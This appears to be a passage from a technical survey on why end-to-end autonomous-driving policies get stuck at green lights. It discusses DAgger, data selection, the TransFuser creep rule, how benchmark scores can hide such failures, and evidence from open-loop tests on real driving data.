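The methods above all rework recordings of a competent driver, who never stays stopped at a green light for a minute. DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, adds such situations to the training data.

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, sometimes with the expert taking some of the actions, and record what it encounters.
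3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each recorded frame.
4. Add these frames and labels to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat.

If a policy stays stuck at a green light for a minute, DAgger adds 600 frames with a speed of zero and an expert throttle of 0.7. With the original red-light example included, the expert accelerates in 605 frames and waits in 300. Neither "never accelerate" nor "repeat the last action" predicts the new labels. Always accelerating from rest would be wrong on the 300 waiting frames, so training now strongly favors using the light to decide. DAgger may also help if the network mistakes a green light for a red one, as in some of the stuck cars in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, because the expert labels the frames that the network misread.

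*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* gives a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Suppose a policy has to infer a hidden fact c, such as whether there is a reason to wait, from past states s and actions a. A policy trained only on recordings treats its own past actions as the expert's:

p(c | history) ∝ p(c) · Πᵢ π_E(aᵢ | c, sᵢ) · T(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

Here π_E is the probability that the expert would take that action, and T describes how the world responds. An expert rarely stands still without a reason, so each further moment at rest raises the probability the policy assigns to needing to wait, even though the policy itself caused the stop. Training on the policy's own driving removes the factor π_E, so its past actions no longer count as evidence.

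The paper illustrates this with a game in which one of five options is correct. The expert knows which, while the learner gets only noisy feedback. In some settings, a learner trained on recordings picked an option at random and repeated it for 2,000 steps, so it was right only a fifth of the time. The learner trained on its own behaviour matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. The analysis assumes that the hidden fact stays the same, whereas a traffic light changes. The paper also argues that, without such interaction, strong guarantees are hard to give for methods like those of Wen and Chuang.

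### Why DAgger did not settle the matter

In practice, the gains were modest. The table compares DAgger with plain policies in dense traffic, per 100 drives, and all the policies received several frames. The timeouts for Wen and colleagues are again the drives left after subtracting successes and collisions.

| Study | Training | Successes | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, speed supplied | Plain | 33.0 | 52.1 | about 15 |
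| | DAgger, 120,000 labels | 35.2 | 60.0 | about 5 |
| Wen and colleagues, speed withheld | Plain | 25.7 | 60.9 | about 13 |
| | DAgger, 120,000 labels | 28.3 | 62.7 | about 9 |
| Chuang and colleagues, speed withheld | Plain | 34.1 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| | DAgger, 150,000 labels | 42.7 | 35.0 | 23.0 |

Timeouts fell in all three comparisons, as expected if the new labels teach stuck cars to move, but collisions rose each time. When the policy was given the car's speed, the average speed also rose, from 11.8 to 18.5 km/h. The cars seem to have become more willing to drive without becoming equally good at judging when it was safe. Some of the extra collisions may also have involved cars that would otherwise have stood still until they timed out. In dense traffic in a new town, Chuang and colleagues found no benefit from DAgger, which had 12.0 successes, compared with 15.3 for the plain policy.

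One possible reason is the small amount of new data. CARLA100 has 3.6 million frames, so 120,000 labelled frames add only about 3%, and many of those show ordinary driving. Prakash and colleagues started with a much smaller set of 10 hours and added 2 hours each round, but success still began to fall after the second round. DAgger did no better than adding steering disturbances to the expert's recordings, which requires no labelling of the policy's own driving. Prakash and colleagues explain that routine driving accumulated faster than rare situations, much as it had when Codevilla and colleagues added more expert data. *Supplementary Material for Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning* (Prakash, Behl and colleagues, 2020) shows that the mix of commands and controls after DAgger closely resembles that of the original recordings.

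Prakash and colleagues therefore combined DAgger with frame selection. In each round, they recorded about 15 hours of the policy's driving and kept only the most informative frames, about 2 hours' worth in the first round. To hold the dataset at 10 hours, they removed expert frames at random. In dense traffic in the training town and weather, their policy completed 72 of 100 drives, compared with 46 for behaviour cloning with steering disturbances. In a new town with the same weather, it completed 40, compared with 22. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) used a similar scheme, in which expert recordings always make up at least 20% of the data.

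This selection was not designed for inertia. The criterion that worked best in new conditions chose the frames with the largest braking errors, because most failures came from braking too little. At a green light, it would select frames where a stuck policy holds the brake, but not frames where the policy presses neither pedal, because the braking error is then zero. A criterion based on throttle error would catch both cases, but Prakash and colleagues do not report one. They also warn that too many rare situations in the data can cause "excessive stopping".

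DAgger is also harder to use outside a simulator. CARLA's scripted expert can label every frame of a one-minute standstill, but a human would have to judge how far to press a pedal while the policy controls the car. *HG-DAgger* (2018) lets the human take over by turning the steering wheel and hand back control with a button. If the policy stayed stopped at a green light, the driver would probably take over and pull away at once. The recording would contain only about half a second of the car at rest with the throttle pressed, or roughly 5 frames, compared with 600 from the one-minute standstill in CARLA.

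## Restart rules in the controller, and their use in current driving systems

The remedies so far try to change what the network learns. An engineer can also leave the network unchanged and have the controller drive the car forward after a long standstill. Chitta and colleagues added such a creep rule to TransFuser in 2022, and one of the best-scoring CARLA systems had one switched on by default until March 2026.

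### The TransFuser creep rule, step by step

The creep rule temporarily replaces the target speed that TransFuser's controller calculates from the waypoints.

1. The controller measures how long the car has been standing still.
2. After 55 seconds without movement, it sets the target speed to 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h), whatever the waypoints indicate.
3. It keeps this target for 1.5 seconds, then goes back to following the waypoints.
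4. If the laser scanner (lidar) detects anything in a small rectangle in front of the car, the controller cancels the push.

Chitta and colleagues chose 55 seconds because it is longer than the expected wait at a red light. A push moves the car less than 6 metres, since it has to accelerate from rest. They added the lidar check because a timer can't distinguish a stuck car from one waiting in a traffic jam.

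Latent TransFuser, the image-only version, has no lidar. Its network already learns to detect vehicles as an extra training task, so the controller checks whether any detected object overlaps the rectangle. This check is weaker than the lidar one because it depends on the detector, whereas lidar registers a solid object without having to recognise it. As the paper describes it, the detector locates only vehicles, so a pedestrian standing in front of the car would not cancel the push.

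### Why a short push can be enough

For a policy with a speed input, a push gets the stopped car moving slowly. The speed reading then matches recorded frames in which the expert was accelerating, so the network should keep the car moving. The push also changes the view.

The standard TransFuser has no speed input and receives only one moment at a time, so a push can help it only by changing the view. Moving a few metres may take the car past the stop line, away from a view that usually goes with waiting in the training data. In the earlier comparison, the creep rule added 22 percentage points of route completion with a speed input and 14 without one. That fits the idea that a push helps more when it changes both the speed input and the view, but the policy with the speed input also had more room to improve.

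In that comparison, the lidar check was active throughout each drive, not just during pushes. A car with an object in the rectangle could not creep forward, so the extra distance came from cars with free space immediately ahead. Some of these cars may still have been in gridlock, which can leave gaps of a few metres.

A push can also fail. If the network still plans to stop, the controller brakes again and the car waits up to another 55 seconds. The push may have left it beyond the stop line, inside the junction.

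### What the rule does not fix

A restart rule does not change the policy, so the car can get stuck again at the next light. Three such stops add nearly three minutes to a drive.

The push may also come at the wrong time, because the rule does not depend on the colour of the light. Suppose a light alternates between 20 seconds of green and 30 seconds of red, and a car stops with 10 seconds of red left. If the car stays stopped through the whole green phase, the push comes 25 seconds into the next red. The rectangle covers only the area directly ahead, so a car approaching from the side may be outside it.

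The safety check can itself keep a car stopped. Chitta and colleagues tested a single TransFuser network with the check always on and with it on only during creeping. On the public routes where they had tuned the rectangle's size, keeping the check always on raised the driving score from 42.5 to 49.5. On the CARLA Leaderboard's secret routes, it lowered the score from 50.6 to 41.9 and route completion from 74% to 59%. They conclude that the check may not work on unfamiliar road layouts, and they describe creeping as a simple solution to a problem that "deserves more study".

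### How a restart rule can hide the fault in a score

CARLA records a car as blocked only after 180 seconds without action, so a creep rule that acts after 55 seconds can move the car before it is recorded as blocked. A car could therefore get stuck at ten green lights in a row without a blocked event, if the rule restarted it each time and the time limit was long enough.

The delay would barely affect the main scores either. Leaderboard 2.0 has a penalty for driving too slowly, which multiplies the score by 0.7 at worst. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Material for LEAD* that Bench2Drive leaves this penalty out of both its driving score and its success rate. A drive with a needless 55-second wait can therefore count as a complete success.

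Short routes also make rare failures harder to see. Bench2Drive's 220 routes are about 150 metres long, with one difficult scenario each. If a policy failed to restart after 2% of its stops, it would finish 98% of routes with one stop, but only 67% of routes with 20 stops. Counting the creep rule's activations per kilometre would reveal the fault on routes of any length.

Timeouts also need to be counted. The table shows results that Jaeger and colleagues compiled in 2023 for Longest6, the 36 routes used in the earlier TransFuser comparison. TCP is a camera-based policy that combines waypoints with direct pedal commands. InterFuser predicts the path and surrounding objects with a network and chooses the speed with hand-written rules.

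| System | Route completion | Blocked per km | Timed out per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 72% | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| InterFuser | 74% | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| TransFuser, with creep rule | 93% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| TransFuser++ | 94% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Scripted expert | 90% | 0.09 | 0.07 |

InterFuser and TransFuser++ have the same blocked rate, equivalent to two or three of the 36 drives, but InterFuser's timeout rate is equivalent to about 20. Its delays can't come directly from a learned link between low speed and no acceleration, because its network doesn't choose the speed. The expert's figures show that traffic also holds up some cars.

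### TransFuser++ and the return of the speed input

TransFuser++ takes the car's measured speed as an input, although adding that input had made the 2022 TransFuser worse. TransFuser++ had no blocked events in 144 drives on the routes mentioned earlier in two unfamiliar towns (16 combinations of route and weather, each driven three times by each of three trained networks). A policy can therefore use speed as an input and still rarely stay stopped for three minutes.

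This does not show that the speed input had become harmless, because Jaeger and colleagues did not test TransFuser++ without it. Other improvements could have reduced blocked events. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 per kilometre in their version of the older TransFuser to 0.01 in TransFuser++. A car wedged against a pole also counts as blocked, and a creep rule would not free it. In one of their examples, the researchers steered a TransFuser that received only turn commands onto the pavement, where it got stuck.

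The controller in TransFuser++ also limits how much averaging the target speeds can help a stopped car, because it brakes fully when the predicted probability of stopping passes a threshold (50% by default). In the earlier example of a green light with a 60% probability of stopping, this car would stay stopped even though the average target speed was 7.2 km/h. On Longest6, Jaeger and colleagues lowered the threshold to 33% to reduce collisions, but a lower threshold also makes starting harder. In the unfamiliar towns, route completion was 98% with a 50% threshold and 95% with a 25% threshold. They attribute the loss to unnecessary braking, though the difference is within the variation between training runs.

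Jaeger and colleagues describe a controller rule for stop signs, though not a creep rule. The car often slowed for a sign and then drove on once the marking on the road was out of view. They programmed the controller to store the sign and brake until the car had stopped, which raised the driving score from 60 to 70. Hand-written rules can thus account for part of a score that readers might credit to the network.

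### When a car stops on purpose

In the 2024 CARLA competition, a later version of TransFuser++ used the early-stopping strategy described earlier. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* explains how the researchers chose the stopping point. Suppose infractions multiply the score by a factor I for each kilometre driven. After a fraction x of a route of L kilometres, the expected driving score is about

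100 · x · I^(L·x)

The first factor, x, grows as the car drives, while the infraction factor shrinks. The score is highest after −1/ln(I) kilometres, or at the end of the route if that comes first. The researchers estimated I at 0.43, which puts the highest score at 1.18 km on routes averaging about 10 km. They set the target speed to zero after 1.5 km to allow for error in the estimate.

In their tests on 20 long routes in Town 13, which they had withheld from training, the same system scored 1.08 and completed 50% of the distance when it kept driving, but scored 3.73 and completed 11% when it stopped after about a kilometre. They infer that every good entry in the competition stopped early in some way, deliberately or not. Low route completion in those results is therefore poor evidence of inertia.

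### The leading systems of 2025 and 2026

Nguyen and colleagues trained TransFuser v6 (TFv6), the successor to TransFuser++, on demonstrations from their LEAD expert. *History of the TransFuser Family* ranks it as the best model on all Leaderboard 2.0 benchmarks as of December 2025. The main text of the LEAD paper doesn't mention a creep rule, but the released code includes one. Nguyen and colleagues switched it off by default on 18 March 2026, after doing the same in January for a stop-sign rule and a filter that smooths position estimates. Reproducing the published results requires switching all three back on.

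The absence of a restart rule from a paper is therefore weak evidence that the system has none. This also applies to the 2023 and 2024 TransFuser++ papers, neither of which describes one.

According to the release notes, performance without the three components "should be comparable". If so, the creep rule had become nearly unnecessary for scoring well, because TFv6 seldom gets stuck, because getting stuck seldom shows in the benchmark scores, or both. But switching off all three components together can't isolate the creep rule's effect, since a loss from removing one could cancel a gain from removing another.

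TFv6 probably still takes the car's speed as an input. The conference abstract by Nguyen and colleagues lists odometry, which measures the car's motion, among the learner's sensors. Like TransFuser++, the network predicts a target speed and leaves a controller to operate the pedals.

The table compares TFv6 with three other recent systems, using figures from Nguyen and colleagues. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, which combines image and language processing with driving. HiP-AD is a camera-only planner. The Longest6 v2 routes are about 2 km long.

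| System | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate | Longest6 v2 route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 69.1% | 56% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 67.2% | 70% |
| TransFuser++ (2024 version) | 83.5 | 67.3% | 70% |
| TFv6 | 95.2 | 86.8% | 91% |

These figures put an upper limit on how often cars got stuck. A blocked or timed-out drive can't count as a success, so at most 13.2% of TFv6's Bench2Drive drives and 32.8% of SimLingo's can have ended that way. If stuck cars stopped halfway along the route on average, the driving score gives a tighter limit for TFv6. Those cars would lose at least 50 points on average, and TFv6's average loss across all drives is 4.8 points, so fewer than 10% of its drives can have ended that way. The true shares are probably well below these limits, because collisions and other infractions also cause failures.

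A car has more chances to fail to restart on a longer route. HiP-AD scores higher than SimLingo on Bench2Drive but completes much less of Longest6 v2. In Town 13, where routes average 12.4 km, TFv6 completed only 40% of the distance when its training data excluded that town. According to the supplementary material, these results don't involve deliberate early stopping. A route can still end early because the car is blocked, runs out of time or strays more than 30 metres from the route. Nguyen and colleagues found that straying became more common after they made the policy less inclined to steer straight for the next navigation point, so the uncompleted distance can't be attributed to inertia.

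Two of the changes Nguyen and colleagues made to the expert may also help a stopped car start. The previous expert sometimes stopped unrealistically close to the stop line at certain traffic lights, such as overhead ones. They increased the stopping distance to suit the camera's view, so a policy that copies the expert is more likely to see the light change. The new expert also no longer brakes for pedestrians who are standing still, which removes some waits with no clear end. They did not test either change separately or measure restarts, so the effect on inertia is unknown.

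### Evidence from real vehicles

The blocked-drive counts above all come from simulation. Chitta and colleagues tested only in simulation. Nguyen and colleagues also ran open-loop tests of a camera-only version of TFv6 on recordings of real driving, but left closed-loop tests on real roads to future work.

Such tests can penalise a missed start. NAVSIM v1 checks a four-second plan for collisions and for leaving the road. For plans that pass both checks, the score is

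(5 × time-to-collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1. A plan to stay stopped at a green light could score 0 for progress and 1 on every other term, and still get 7/12, or 58%, overall. The camera-only TFv6 averaged 86.4% across all kinds of scenes, with no separate result for starts.

The Waymo test is stricter. It compares a plan with three paths that human raters have scored out of 10. When the car starts from rest, a plan can earn a path's full score only if it is within 2 metres of that path lengthwise after three seconds. A car pulling away at 1.5 metres per second squared is 6.75 metres ahead by then. A plan to stay stopped would get the minimum score of 4, unless one of the rated paths also stayed nearly still. But neither open-loop test can show whether a missed start would turn into a permanent stop.

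A car that stands still on a public road for no visible reason may not have a learned fault. A separate safety system may have stopped it after a sensor failure, or it may be waiting for instructions from a remote operator. These cases can look the same in a bystander's video, but an investigator could tell them apart from the vehicle's logs if the logs record what the planner requested, whether another system was holding the brake, and whether the car had requested remote assistance.

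Even when a planner requests zero speed on a clear road, the cause may be an error in detecting the traffic light's color. To attribute the stop to the speed shortcut, engineers would need to use the vehicle's recorded sensor data to repeat the speed-input test described earlier.
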